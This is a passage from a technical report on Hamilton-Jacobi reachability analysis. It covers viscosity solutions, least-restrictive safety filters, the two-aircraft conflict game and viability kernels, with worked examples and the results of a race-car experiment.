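But a zigzag with two peaks of height ½ also satisfies the equation except at its kinks, as does one with a thousand peaks of height 1/1000, and there are infinitely many others. As the number of peaks grows, these zigzags approach the function that is 0 everywhere, which doesn't satisfy the equation at any point. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025) note in *Viscosity CBFs* that a solution often doesn't exist if its derivative must be continuous, and often isn't unique if it only has to satisfy the equation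 almost everywhere. Neural networks trained to satisfy the equation at sampled states face the same difficulty, since a zigzag satisfies it at every sample that isn't on a kink.

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions in the early 1980s to deal with this problem. Their definition tests a kink with smooth functions ψ that touch φ there. For the equation |φ'| − 1 = 0, the conditions are

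- |ψ'| − 1 ≤ 0 wherever ψ touches φ from above,
- |ψ'| − 1 ≥ 0 wherever ψ touches φ from below.

At the peak of 1 − |x|, any smooth function that touches from above has a slope between −1 and 1, so 1 − |x| satisfies the first condition. It also satisfies the second, because no smooth function can touch the peak from below. The two-peak zigzag has a valley at 0, where the constant function ψ = 0 touches it from below. ψ has slope 0, and 0 − 1 is negative, so the zigzag fails the second condition. Every zigzag with more than one peak has a valley and fails in the same way, so 1 − |x| is the only viscosity solution.

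The name comes from another way to find this solution, which is to add a small term that smooths it as viscosity smooths the flow of a fluid. The equation becomes −εφ'' + |φ'| = 1. At the bottom of a smooth valley, φ' is 0 and φ'' is not negative, so the left side is at most 0 and cannot equal 1. The smooth solution can therefore have a rounded peak but no valleys. As ε shrinks to zero, it approaches 1 − |x|.

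The sign of the equation matters. Written as 1 − |φ'| = 0, it has the viscosity solution |x| − 1, with a valley in place of the peak. *Viscosity CBFs* warns about this effect, and Hirsch and colleagues keep a minus sign in front of the whole reachability equation for avoiding a set:

−min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l − V } = 0.

With this sign, the value function is the unique viscosity solution, which grid-based numerical schemes are designed to approximate.

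### The comparison principle

A *subsolution* v₋ satisfies only the condition for smooth functions that touch from above, and its terminal values are at most l. Where it is smooth, this means ∂v₋/∂t + H ≥ 0 and v₋ ≤ l. A *supersolution* v₊ satisfies only the condition for functions that touch from below, and its terminal values are at least l. The comparison principle states that a subsolution never lies above a supersolution:

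v₋(x, t) ≤ v₊(x, t) for every x and every t ≤ T.

Hirsch and colleagues prove it for continuous Hamiltonians that satisfy two bounds. First, |H(x, λ) − H(x, μ)| must be at most K(1 + |x|)·|λ − μ| for gradients λ and μ, where K is a constant. Second, within any bounded region, |H(x, λ) − H(y, λ)| must be at most M|x − y|·(1 + |λ|), where M is a constant that may depend on the region.

Uniqueness follows because a viscosity solution is both a subsolution and a supersolution. Given any two solutions, each lies at or below the other, so they are equal.

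The principle is also useful for safety. The true V is a supersolution, so any subsolution v₋ lies at or below it, and the set where v₋ ≤ 0 contains the whole true tube. When v₋ is smooth, this follows because the control can keep v₋ from falling whatever the disturbance does. Since l is never below v₋, l stays at or above the starting value of v₋ along such a trajectory.

For the braking car with gap r and speed v, an analyst who assumes braking at 8 m/s² uses the function r − v²/16. The real car can brake at 10 m/s², so the Hamiltonian of this function is −v + 10v/8 = v/4. The Hamiltonian is never negative and the function never exceeds r, so the function is a subsolution and gives a cautious tube. If the analyst assumes 11 m/s², the function is r − v²/22 and the Hamiltonian is −v + 10v/11 = −v/11. This is negative when the car is moving, so the function is not a subsolution, which matches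 the earlier crash from 19 metres.

### From the gradient to a safety filter

The value function also provides a controller. At each state, the controller chooses the input that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian:

u*(x, t) = arg max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d).

For the braking car, V = r − v²/20 and the term that contains u is −(v/10)·u. This term is largest for the strongest braking, u = −10, at every speed and every gap, so a car at 20 m/s with 500 metres of free road would brake fully at once. The controller keeps the car as far from danger as possible and does not account for its need to reach a destination. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) attributes this conservatism to the fact that such a controller never lets V fall.

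A *least-restrictive safety filter* lets another controller drive for as long as possible. This nominal controller can be a human, a planner or a trained policy, and it needs no safety guarantee of its own. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives the rule:

- if V(x) > 0, apply the nominal input,
- if V(x) = 0, apply u*(x).

*DualGuard MPPI* (2025) explains that intervening at the boundary is enough because the input u* keeps V constant or raises it, so the system doesn't enter the tube. For the car at 20 m/s, the filter does nothing until the gap shrinks to 20 metres, then brakes fully.

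The rule uses V without a time argument because the filter has to work indefinitely. The tube typically stops growing once the horizon is long enough, and *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) computes it over such a horizon. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, a horizon of 2 seconds is enough.

A computer checks V only at intervals, so the filter has to intervene while V is still slightly positive. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second. A filter that runs ten times a second and brakes only once V reaches 0 could therefore start braking up to 2 metres too late.

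Another drawback is that the controls change abruptly. The optimal input usually lies at one of its limits, and the filter switches it on and off at the boundary. In the obstacle-avoidance example of *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, this produced a jittery control signal that jumped to the limits near the obstacle.

A gentler filter lets V fall, but more slowly as the system nears the boundary. It allows any input for which V changes at a rate of at least −α(V), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition comes from *control barrier functions*, a related method for keeping a system inside a safe set. With α(V) = V/2, a car at 20 m/s may still coast at a gap of 60 metres, must brake at 7.5 m/s² or more at 30 metres, and must brake fully at 20 metres. Control barrier value functions build this allowance into the value function.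 *Viscosity CBFs* proves that the time-independent ones are exactly the control barrier functions in the viscosity sense, which allows functions with kinks.

Kinks cause trouble for any controller that uses the gradient. Recall the point that moves right at speed 1, steers up or down at speeds up to 1, and must avoid the obstacle at 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, |x₂| ≤ 4. Near the centre line in front of the obstacle, safe states have the value

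V = (1 − x₁ + |x₂|)/√2.

On the line x₂ = 0, steering fully up and steering fully down are equally good, and the slope of V in the x₂ direction jumps from −1/√2 to 1/√2. A program that estimates this slope from one grid point above the line and one below gets 0, so all steering inputs appear equally good, including no steering. At (1, 0), where the filter has to intervene, a program that breaks the tie by going straight sends the point into the obstacle. Using the slope from either side avoids this error, because steering fully in either direction keeps the point safe.

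Even an exact gradient cannot always give a smooth controller. *Viscosity CBFs* gives the example x' = u, where u can only be −1 or 1 and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Steering back towards the middle keeps the state safe but requires switching the input somewhere. The only controllers without a jump are "always −1" and "always 1", and both eventually drive the state out of the safe interval.

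## Aircraft conflict resolution, the founding application

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford developed the equations of the previous section while working on a problem about two aircraft flying at the same altitude, where the pilot of one does not know what the other will do. They wanted to find the relative positions from which that pilot can still guarantee that the aircraft stay five miles apart. They took much of the mathematics from the study of pursuit games.

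### From pursuit games to air traffic

In a differential game, players continuously steer a system whose motion follows a differential equation. Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, traces the subject to Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit and evasion in the 1950s. Isaacs (1954) examined how to define such a game mathematically in *Differential Games II*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. His 1965 book included the game of two cars, in which a pursuer tries to come within a fixed distance of an evader. Both cars move in a plane at constant speed, and each has a minimum turning radius.

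Merz (1972), in *The game of two identical cars*, solved the case in which both cars have the same speed and turning radius. Isaacs had treated only a faster pursuer, and had studied optimal play only on the boundary between capture and escape, which Merz calls the barrier. For identical cars, the barrier encloses a finite region, because an evader travelling parallel to the pursuer can copy the pursuer's every turn and keep its distance forever. In this report's terms, the barrier is the edge of the failure tube over an unlimited horizon.

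The first uses were military. The US Air Force funded Merz's research, and *Aircraft Missile Avoidance* recast the game of two cars with a missile as the pursuer and an aircraft as the evader.

Civil aviation became interested in the problem in the 1990s through a proposal called free flight, which would let pilots choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds instead of following fixed airways. Pappas, Tomlin and Sastry (1996), in *Conflict Resolution for Multi-Agent Hybrid Systems*, proposed that aircraft resolve conflicts locally by coordinating. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998), in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, surrounded each aircraft with a protected zone of radius 2.5 nautical miles, so two zones overlap when the aircraft are less than five nautical miles apart. They treated the other pilot's actions as a disturbance and planned for the worst of them, even though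 that pilot doesn't want to collide.

### From six coordinates to three

Each aircraft has a position (X, Y) and a heading θ, which makes six numbers for the pair. Separation depends only on where one aircraft is relative to the other, so three numbers are enough. Put the evader, aircraft 1, at the origin, facing along the positive x-axis. The pursuer is then x units ahead and y units to the left, and its heading differs by ψ:

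x = cos θ₁·(X₂ − X₁) + sin θ₁·(Y₂ − Y₁),

y = −sin θ₁·(X₂ − X₁) + cos θ₁·(Y₂ − Y₁),

ψ = θ₂ − θ₁.

For example, if the evader is at (10, 20) flying north and the pursuer is at (10, 50) flying south, then x = 30, y = 0 and ψ = 180°. With 100 grid points per coordinate, the reduction shrinks the grid from a trillion points to a million.

Let both aircraft fly at speed v, and let u and d be the turn rates of the evader and the pursuer, positive to the left. The relative dynamics are

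x' = −v + v cos ψ + u·y,

y' = v sin ψ − u·x,

ψ' = d − u.

The terms u·y and −u·x appear because the coordinate system turns with the evader. When the evader turns left, an aircraft straight ahead moves to the right in the evader's view. If both aircraft can also accelerate, their speeds become two more state variables, as in the five-variable version by CMU Intent Lab.

The target function is l = √(x² + y²) − 5, and it does not depend on ψ because a loss of separation can happen at any relative heading. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the rates at which V changes with x, y and ψ. Substituting the dynamics into ∇V·f and collecting the terms with u and d gives

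∇V·f = −v·p₁ + v·(p₁ cos ψ + p₂ sin ψ) + u·(p₁y − p₂x − p₃) + d·p₃.

The two turn rates appear in separate terms, so each player can optimize its own. If both rates lie between −1 and 1, the evader's best choice of u contributes |p₁y − p₂x − p₃|, while the pursuer's best choice of d contributes −|p₃|. The Hamiltonian is therefore

H = −v·p₁ + v·(p₁ cos ψ + p₂ sin ψ) + |p₁y − p₂x − p₃| − |p₃|.

Swapping the signs of the last two terms would describe a different game, in which aircraft 1 seeks a collision and aircraft 2 tries to prevent it.

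On the edge of the five-mile disc, the gradient of l is (x/5, y/5, 0), so both coefficients of the turn rates are zero. Turning has no immediate effect on the separation there. If φ is the direction from the evader to the pursuer, the separation changes at the rate

v·(cos(φ − ψ) − cos φ).

In a head-on encounter this equals −2v cos φ. The pursuer can then enter the disc only through the front half of its edge, since it is already moving away at the rear half. Merz and Tomlin et al. had to examine how the two coefficients change over time to find which way each aircraft was turning just before contact. Merz finds that if the boundary trajectory touches the disc to one side of straight ahead and the headings are not parallel, the pursuer has been turning towards the evader while the evader turns away.

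### The shape of the tube

*Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation* (Mitchell, 2007) presents the standard example with a speed of 5, turn rates of up to 1 and a collision distance of 5. The minimum turning radius, which is the speed divided by the largest turn rate, is also 5. The tube is easiest to picture one relative heading at a time.

When the aircraft fly parallel, with ψ = 0, the slice of the tube is just the disc of radius 5. The evader can escape from anywhere outside the disc by copying the pursuer's turns.

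The head-on slice extends much further. In the optimal play Merz describes, the evader turns hard to one side, and the pursuer turns to cut it off until its own course is tangent to the evader's turning circle, then flies straight. If the pursuer starts from the greatest distance D at which it can still make contact, it ends exactly 5 units behind the evader on the same heading.

We can find D from this description. Let a be the angle through which the pursuer turns, in radians. The evader has to turn through π − a before the headings match, so it travels 5(π − a). The pursuer first travels 5a along an arc. The straight line joining the two turning circles has length 10 cot a, and the pursuer stops 5 units short of its end. Both aircraft fly at the same speed for the same time, so

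5a + 10 cot a − 5 = 5(π − a).

The solution is a ≈ 0.596, or about 34°. The line touches both circles, so D = 10/sin a ≈ 17.8. An evader that meets the pursuer head-on at more than 17.8 units can avoid a loss of separation, but at 17 units it cannot if the pursuer plays perfectly. If both flew straight from 17.8 units apart, they would be 5 units apart after about 1.3 seconds.

Merz compares this slice to a Gothic arch. With these numbers, its sides run straight ahead from the widest points of the disc for 10 units, then curve inwards and meet at the tip. At other headings the boundary also consists of half the disc's edge and two curves that meet at a sharp point, but the arch leans to one side. Stacked by heading, the slices form a cylinder with a bulge that winds around it in a helix. The sharp points form a line along which the evader can turn left or right with equal success, so the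 value function has a kink there.

The choice of origin also affects the shape. Merz put the pursuer at the origin, whereas air traffic applications put the evader there. In *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, Mitchell (2001) explains that this changes how the aircraft's physical motions map into relative coordinates, but not the motions themselves. His solver could not resolve the thin edge of the bulge with the pursuer at the origin, but could with the evader there, even on fairly coarse grids.

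### The equation before 2005

Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry had already written the equation ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, but their derivation assumed a smooth value function, and the game's value function is not smooth. For this example, they traced optimal trajectories backwards from the edge of the disc rather than solving the equation on a grid, and they drew the boundary only as far as the first point where one of the aircraft changes its direction of turn.

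Researchers then tried other formulations, two of which Mitchell and colleagues describe as poorly suited to numerical work. One appeared in a 1999 paper by Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry on controllers for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. The other, from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000), restricted the Hamiltonian to negative values only inside the target set, which could make the solution discontinuous and therefore hard to compute accurately.

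Mitchell and Tomlin published a formulation that worked numerically in 2000 and used it again in a 2001 paper with Bayen. It has a separate minimization step that is unsound for some nonconvex problems, so Mitchell and colleagues restrict it to problems with a convex Hamiltonian and a convex target set. In 2005 they returned to the equation with min{0, H} and proved it for viscosity solutions, so kinks in the value function no longer invalidate it.

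### A benchmark with a known answer

This game is useful for testing solvers because few nonlinear games in three dimensions have a known solution. Researchers now call it Air3D and also use it to test neural methods such as DeepReach. Mitchell's 2001 report gives explicit formulas for most points on the boundary. The rest require solving a pair of trigonometric equations numerically.

Because V is zero on the true boundary, Mitchell tests the computed value function by interpolating it at boundary points given by the formulas and recording how far each result is from zero. If the computed function has a slope of 1 near the boundary, this number is also the distance between the computed and true boundaries. The sample needs to include the sharp points where the evader can turn either way, because the largest errors are likely there.

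Mitchell's first check used about 60,000 points, and the maximum error was never much more than the width of a grid cell. By 2005, Mitchell and colleagues had repeated the test with about 240,000 points. The average error was less than 3% of a cell width, and the maximum was about one cell width. On finer grids, the maximum error fell almost in proportion to the cell width, and the average error fell faster.

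This is strong evidence that the solver finds the right boundary in this game. However, the known answer covers only vehicles with identical speeds and turn rates, and it can't be used to check V away from the boundary.

### Manoeuvres that pilots can fly

The optimal strategy may require a pilot to turn as hard as possible and reverse the turn at exactly the right moment. Air traffic controllers use simpler instructions, such as a change of heading or speed, so the Berkeley and Stanford researchers also computed tubes for manoeuvres made of a few such changes.

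Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry first considered aircraft that keep their headings and change only their speeds. The best response is to fly as slowly as possible if the other aircraft is ahead and as fast as possible if it is behind, but this does not always prevent a conflict. In their example, the first aircraft can fly at speeds from 2 to 4 and the second from 1 to 5. Suppose the second is 10 miles straight ahead on the same heading and slows to 1. The first can only slow to 2, so the separation falls to 5 miles after 5 units of time. A larger initial gap would only delay the conflict.

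Tomlin and colleagues then added a detour in which both aircraft turn by 45°, fly until they have moved far enough sideways, resume their original heading, and later reverse the detour to return to their paths. They computed an unsafe set for each of the four modes: cruising, turning left, flying straight and turning right. A state that is unsafe while cruising may be safe after a turn, so only the states that are unsafe in every mode remain unsafe when the aircraft can switch in time. The calculation also gives the distance the aircraft must be apart when they switch. It covers the worst case for the other aircraft's speed but assumes that the other aircraft cooperates, because both have to turn at the same moment.

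The 2000 paper by Tomlin and colleagues uses a similar approach for a roundabout. Each aircraft turns 90° to its right, flies half a circle and then resumes its original heading. The unknowns are the distance at which the aircraft should start the maneuver and the smallest safe radius of the circle. Both aircraft fly at the same known speed and switch modes together.

Tomlin, Mitchell and Ghosh (2001), in *Safety verification of conflict resolution manoeuvres*, studied manoeuvres made up of segments with constant heading, bank angle or airspeed. Mitchell's 2007 slides show a seven-segment version in which the unsafe set is smaller if the aircraft can choose when to start. The slides also mark states where the aircraft are safe if they continue as they are but unsafe if they begin the manoeuvre, so an automatic system that starts it as soon as a possible conflict is detected could itself cause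 a conflict.

### A test on recorded flights

Mitchell and colleagues also tested the two-aircraft game as an alarm for air traffic controllers, using flight plans and successive radar positions from the Enhanced Traffic Management System. For each pair of aircraft with potentially conflicting paths, they played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the evader. They looked up the tube for the relevant speeds and turn rates in a precomputed collection, and flagged a conflict if one aircraft was inside the other's tube.

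In one case, an aircraft from Philadelphia was approaching San Francisco when a second aircraft, flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles, entered the first aircraft's tube. Later radar data indicate that the controller resolved the conflict by sending the first aircraft down to 24,000 feet.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,600 cases from the Oakland centre, which controls traffic over northern California and Nevada. They report that it caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. Mitchell later gave slightly different figures for a one-hour sample of 1,590 pairs, with 1,555 free of conflict, 25 detected conflicts and two false alerts. These figures don't account for the other eight pairs.

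The low number of false alarms is the more informative result, because a worst-case method could easily have flagged far more pairs. The evidence that it misses nothing is weaker. If the sample contained only about 25 real conflicts, a method that misses 11% of conflicts would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty. Mitchell also describes checking whether an aircraft had deviated from its path only after the method had flagged the pair. That check can identify false alarms but not missed conflicts, and neither account explains how the researchers would have found a missed one.

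The recorded pilots were also not trying to collide, so the test shows how the alarm behaves in ordinary traffic. The guarantee against a worst-case pursuer depends on the theorem and the accuracy of the solver, and it assumes two aircraft flying level at constant speed, with known limits on their turn rates. The controller in the San Francisco case resolved the conflict with an altitude change, which the model doesn't include. The test also didn't involve a computer steering an aircraft. Mitchell's slides illustrate that use with Softwalls, a safety filter that acts on the evader's turns.

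Rodney Teo and Claire Tomlin applied the method to landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where an aircraft that veers off course leaves its neighbour little time to react. They and their colleagues later demonstrated the method in flight.

Operational collision avoidance systems use different methods. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) advises pilots to climb or descend. In their 1998 paper, Tomlin and colleagues pointed out that nobody had formally verified these advisories. ACAS X, developed to succeed TCAS, uses dynamic programming, as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does, but with a probabilistic model of aircraft motion. It balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi tube is computed without probabilities. Neural networks trained to reproduce the tables of one ACAS X variant later became a common test case for verifying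 fixed neural controllers.

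## Viability and discriminating kernels

Viability theory addresses the same safety question using sets of states instead of a value function. Jean-Pierre Aubin and other mathematicians developed it from the 1980s onwards. Given a constraint set K of states the designer allows, the problem is to find the states from which the system can stay in K forever. The failure set is everything outside K.

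### The two kernels

The *viability kernel* of K contains every state from which some control signal keeps the system in K for ever:

Viab(K) = {x ∈ K : ∃u(·) ∀s ≥ 0: x(s) ∈ K}.

For the undisturbed braking car, K is r ≥ 0 and the kernel is the set of states from which the car can still stop, r ≥ v²/20.

A set is viable if, from each of its states, some control keeps the system in the set forever. The viability kernel of K is the largest viable set inside K. To test whether a closed set is viable, it is usually enough to examine its boundary. The *tangency condition* requires that, at every boundary point, at least one admissible control produces a velocity that points into the set or along its boundary. If every admissible control at some boundary point produces an outward velocity, the system has to leave the set from there. On the boundary of the car's kernel, full braking moves the state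 along the curve r = v²/20, and any weaker braking moves it out of the kernel.

A velocity tangent to the boundary of a set can still take the state out of the set. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a disc of radius 1 in which the control can move the state only up or down, at a speed of exactly 1. At the rightmost point, (1, 0), both velocities are tangent to the boundary, but the state leaves the disc whichever way it moves. If vertical velocities between −1 and 1 were also available, the velocity could be set to 0 and the state would stay in the disc. The usual theorem therefore assumes that any weighted average of two available velocities is also available.

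The *discriminating kernel* extends the viability kernel to systems with a disturbance. It is the largest closed subset of K such that, at each boundary point and for each value of the disturbance, some control gives a velocity that points inwards or along the boundary. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, point out that this lets the control depend on the disturbance's current value. In the related *leadership kernel*, the control must be chosen without that information.

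The tubes in this report give the informational advantage to the disturbance, so they correspond to the leadership kernel. For separable dynamics, the leadership and discriminating kernels are the same. In the earlier example x' = u·d, if K is the set x ≥ 0, the discriminating kernel is all of K and the leadership kernel is empty.

Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players*, studies the game in which one player steers towards an open target and the other tries to avoid it. Each player's victory domain is the set of states from which that player can win. Cardaliaguet shows that the two domains together cover everything outside the target, and that their common boundary is semipermeable, meaning that each player can stop the state from crossing it in the direction that would favour the opponent. The barrier in Merz's game of two cars is such a boundary.

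### Kernels as complements of tubes

The viability kernel of K is the complement of the infinite-horizon tube of the forbidden set. For example, suppose a point moves right at a controlled speed between 1 and 2, and the open interval (0, 1) is forbidden. K then consists of the states x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. A point starting at x ≤ 0 must eventually enter the forbidden interval, while a point starting at x ≥ 1 never does, so the kernel is [1, ∞). This is the complement of the infinite-horizon tube of (0, 1), which is (−∞, 1).

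With the closed target [0, 1] used earlier, the tube is (−∞, 1] and its complement is (1, ∞), so the state 1 is in the tube, whereas it is in the kernel when the forbidden interval is open. The infinite-horizon value function V(x) is −½ for x ≤ ½ and x − 1 for x > ½. The kernel for the open forbidden interval is the set where V ≥ 0, and the complement of the closed target's tube is the set where V > 0.

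The disc example shows that the set V ≥ 0 can be slightly larger than the kernel. Starting from (1, 0), switching rapidly enough between up and down can keep the state arbitrarily close to the disc, so V is 0 at (1, 0). But no admissible control signal keeps the state in the disc, so (1, 0) is not in the kernel.

The infinite horizon makes a larger difference. In the moving-point example, the tube for a horizon of T seconds is [−T, 1], which keeps growing as T increases. A 60-second analysis would class the state −61 as safe, although it isn't in the kernel. For the car that never exceeds 20 m/s, by contrast, a horizon of 2 seconds is enough to give the kernel.

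Lygeros (2002) connected the two traditions in *On the relation of reachability to minimum cost optimal control*. He showed how to obtain the sets from the viscosity solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation whose cost is the minimum of a function of the state over the horizon. V uses the same kind of cost, the minimum of l. The journal version of the paper is *On reachability and minimum cost optimal control* (2004).

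If V stops changing as the horizon grows, its time derivative vanishes and the equation becomes

min{ H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V } = 0.

This equation no longer has a terminal condition and can have several solutions. In the moving-point example, the constant function −½ satisfies it, because a constant has H = 0 and l is never below −½. That solution would classify every state as unsafe. By the comparison principle, no solution lies above the infinite-horizon value function, so the value function is the largest solution, just as the kernel is the largest viable set.

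An iterative solver should therefore start from above. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses the result that a solver converges to the viability kernel if it starts by classing too many states as safe. A solver that starts from the constant −½ stays there. Learning methods usually avoid this problem by discounting the future, which makes the solution unique.

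Conversely, a kernel can store a value function. The construction adds one state variable y that never changes and requires y ≤ l(x) at all times. Apart from boundary cases like the disc, the kernel of this enlarged problem contains exactly the pairs (x, y) with y ≤ V(x), so its upper edge is the graph of V. *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) uses a construction of this type for discounted infinite-horizon costs.

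### Saint-Pierre's algorithm

Patrick Saint-Pierre's viability algorithm, published in 1994, computes the kernel by deletion. It replaces continuous motion with steps of a fixed duration and repeats one operation:

K₀ = K, Kₙ₊₁ = {x ∈ Kₙ : some admissible step from x ends in Kₙ}.

The first pass removes the states that must leave K in one step, and the second removes those that must leave within two steps. Under mild conditions, the states that no pass removes form the kernel of the discrete-time system.

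The algorithm runs on a finite grid, so the deletions stop after finitely many passes. A step from one grid point rarely ends exactly on another, so the algorithm counts it as reaching every grid point within a radius r of where it ends. This radius is large enough that every state lies within r of some grid point.

In the moving-point example, suppose the time step is ¼ second and the grid starts at −2, with points ¼ apart. Every state beyond the right end of the grid counts as safe. A real step covers between ¼ and ½, and the radius r is ⅛, so an inflated step covers between ⅛ and ⅝ and reaches the next two grid points. The first pass deletes 0, which leads only to the forbidden points ¼ and ½. The second pass deletes −¼, which leads only to 0 and ¼. After nine passes, every point from −2 to 0 has been deleted, and the remaining points begin at 1, as they should.

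A coarser grid gives the wrong result. With points ½ apart, r is ¼ and an inflated step covers a distance between 0 and ¾. The step can end where it began, although the real point never stops, so the algorithm deletes nothing and classes all of K as viable. The grid spacing therefore has to be small compared with the distance the system travels in one step.

Inflation gives the system options it doesn't have, so the computed set tends to be too large. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes this set as an approximation from the exterior, which generally includes some non-viable points. Their proportion falls as the grid becomes finer. This error is dangerous in a safety analysis because a kernel that is too large corresponds to a tube that is too small.

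*Some Algorithms for Differential Games with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) gives algorithms that find the victory domains of two-player games without computing any trajectories.

### Making the computed kernel safe

Stepping in time also causes an error, because the moving point can cross the whole forbidden interval between two checks. If the time step is ½ second, the point moves a distance between ½ and 1 in each step, so it can go from 0 to exactly 1 in a single step.

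Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues prevent this in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* by first removing every state closer than ρM to the edge of K, where M is an upper bound on the speed and ρ is the time step. The state can move at most ρM between checks. In the moving-point example, M = 2 and ρ = ½ leave only x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 2. The point can't jump this gap, and the computed kernel is [2, ∞), which lies inside the true kernel [1, ∞). A time step of 1/20 second would give [1.1, ∞).

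They also rewrite the recursion as

Kₙ₊₁ = K₀ ∩ Reach(Kₙ),

where Reach(Kₙ) contains the states from which some input leads to Kₙ in one step. Any method that computes such reach sets, or under-approximates them, can then compute kernels without a grid. For linear systems with convex constraints, Maidens and colleagues compare three ways to represent the sets. Polytopes are accurate but become infeasible above four dimensions. Ellipsoids scale better but are less accurate. A method based on support vectors lets the user choose how many boundary points to compute, and so how accurate the result is. Their examples are a six-variable model of the anaesthetic propofol in children and a 20-variable model of heat conduction. They put the practical limit of grid methods at three or four variables.

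Ellipsoidal approximations can also deteriorate rapidly as the horizon grows. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) criticizes an earlier ellipsoidal algorithm for this and uses sampling to approximate the kernel instead. All of these high-dimensional results rely on linear dynamics.

Liniger and Lygeros keep the grid and treat its rounding error as an adversarial disturbance. If the one-step dynamics have Lipschitz constant L in the state, then for any state within r of a grid point, the next state differs by at most L·r from the one computed at the grid point. They add a disturbance of this size to the dynamics and compute the discriminating kernel. The result lies inside the viability kernel and guarantees a safe control for every state in the cell around a surviving grid point, whereas the ordinary algorithm gives no guarantee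 between grid points.

They tested both kernels on miniature race cars about 10 cm long, on a track 37 cm wide. A planner chose among sequences of constant-velocity segments and had to keep the car in the kernel. The coarser grid had about 65 million points, spaced 4 cm apart in position, and the finer grid had about 157 million. The viability kernel contained roughly 35% of the grid points at every resolution tested. The discriminating kernel was smaller on coarse grids and approached the viability kernel as the grid became finer.

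| Planner | Time to compute the kernel | Median planning time | Mean lap time | Steps off the track, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | none | 43.7 ms | 8.77 s | 10 |
| Viability kernel, coarse grid | 5 hours | 0.90 ms | 8.57 s | 0 |
| Viability kernel, fine grid | 12 hours | 0.87 ms | 8.39 s | 3 |
| Discriminating kernel, coarse grid | 44 hours | 0.87 ms | 8.60 s | 1 |
| Discriminating kernel, fine grid | 110 hours | 1.03 ms | 8.41 s | 6 |

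The kernels made planning about 40 to 50 times faster because the planner could discard early any sequences that were bound to violate the constraints. Liniger and Lygeros conclude from their simulations and experiments that the discriminating kernel leads to safer driving, with slightly longer lap times. However, these simulated laps had too few violations to show a difference in safety between the two kernels. The remaining violations don't contradict the theory, because it guarantees safety for the planner's simplified model and the simulation used a more detailed model of the car.

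### Sets and functions compared

Mitchell describes viability kernels and the time-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equation as equivalent in theory. They differ in the problems they apply to directly and in what numerical methods can compute from them.

Viability theory needs weaker assumptions about the dynamics than the Hamilton-Jacobi results of 2005, which required dynamics that vary continuously with the state. It works with the set of possible velocities or next states. This set may change abruptly as the state varies, as long as the set at the jump includes the possibilities from both sides. Liniger and Lygeros use this rule to fit the car's separate velocity modes into the theory.

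Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged two other advantages of viability methods. The methods could handle reachability under state constraints directly, and they had numerical schemes that guaranteed an over-approximation or an under-approximation. Hamilton-Jacobi methods can now also handle state constraints, through the reach-avoid equations of Margellos and Lygeros and of Fisac and colleagues.

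The value function locates the kernel's boundary more accurately than a list of grid points does. A kernel computed on a grid is a list of surviving points, so its edge is only as precise as the grid spacing. Suppose the grid points in the moving-point example are 0.3 apart, at 0.9, 1.2 and so on. The kernel then appears to start at 1.2. The value function is −0.1 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 1.2, and a straight line between these values crosses zero at exactly 1. Because V is continuous, level set schemes can interpolate in this way to locate the boundary within a cell.

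The value function also measures how far a safe state is from danger. The states 1.1 and 50 are both in the kernel, but their values are 0.1 and 49. A safety filter that gradually slows the system needs this information.

Kernels don't involve a time variable, but according to Mitchell and colleagues this saves little computation, because the repeated passes take about as much time and memory as the time dimension does in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation.

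### Certifying part of the kernel

Computing a whole kernel is often too expensive, but an engineer may only need a viable subset of it. With a control barrier function, the engineer proposes a function h and checks that

max_u ∇h·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) wherever h(x) > 0,

where α is the increasing function that limits how fast h may fall. If the condition holds, the control can keep the system in the set h > 0 for ever. If this set also lies inside K, it belongs to the viability kernel, because the kernel contains every viable subset of K.

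The certified subset can be much smaller than the kernel. For the braking car, the earlier subsolution r − v²/16 is a valid control barrier function, but it certifies only the gaps that would be safe with weaker brakes. The method also provides no general way to find h, whereas a reachability calculation produces V from the dynamics and the target function.

The ordinary definition of a control barrier function h requires it to be differentiable, so it cannot certify some useful sets, such as an open square. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch and colleagues test h at kinks using smooth functions that touch it from above, as in the definition of a subsolution. They prove that a continuous function passes this test if and only if it provides what they call the Barrier Guarantee. When α(h) = γh, this guarantees that from any start with h = h₀ > 0, and for any θ below 1, some control signal keeps h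 at or above θ·h₀·e^(−γt) at every later time t.

Allowing kinks makes it possible to combine certificates. Recall the point that moves right and steers up or down to avoid a rectangular obstacle. Two smooth control barrier functions are

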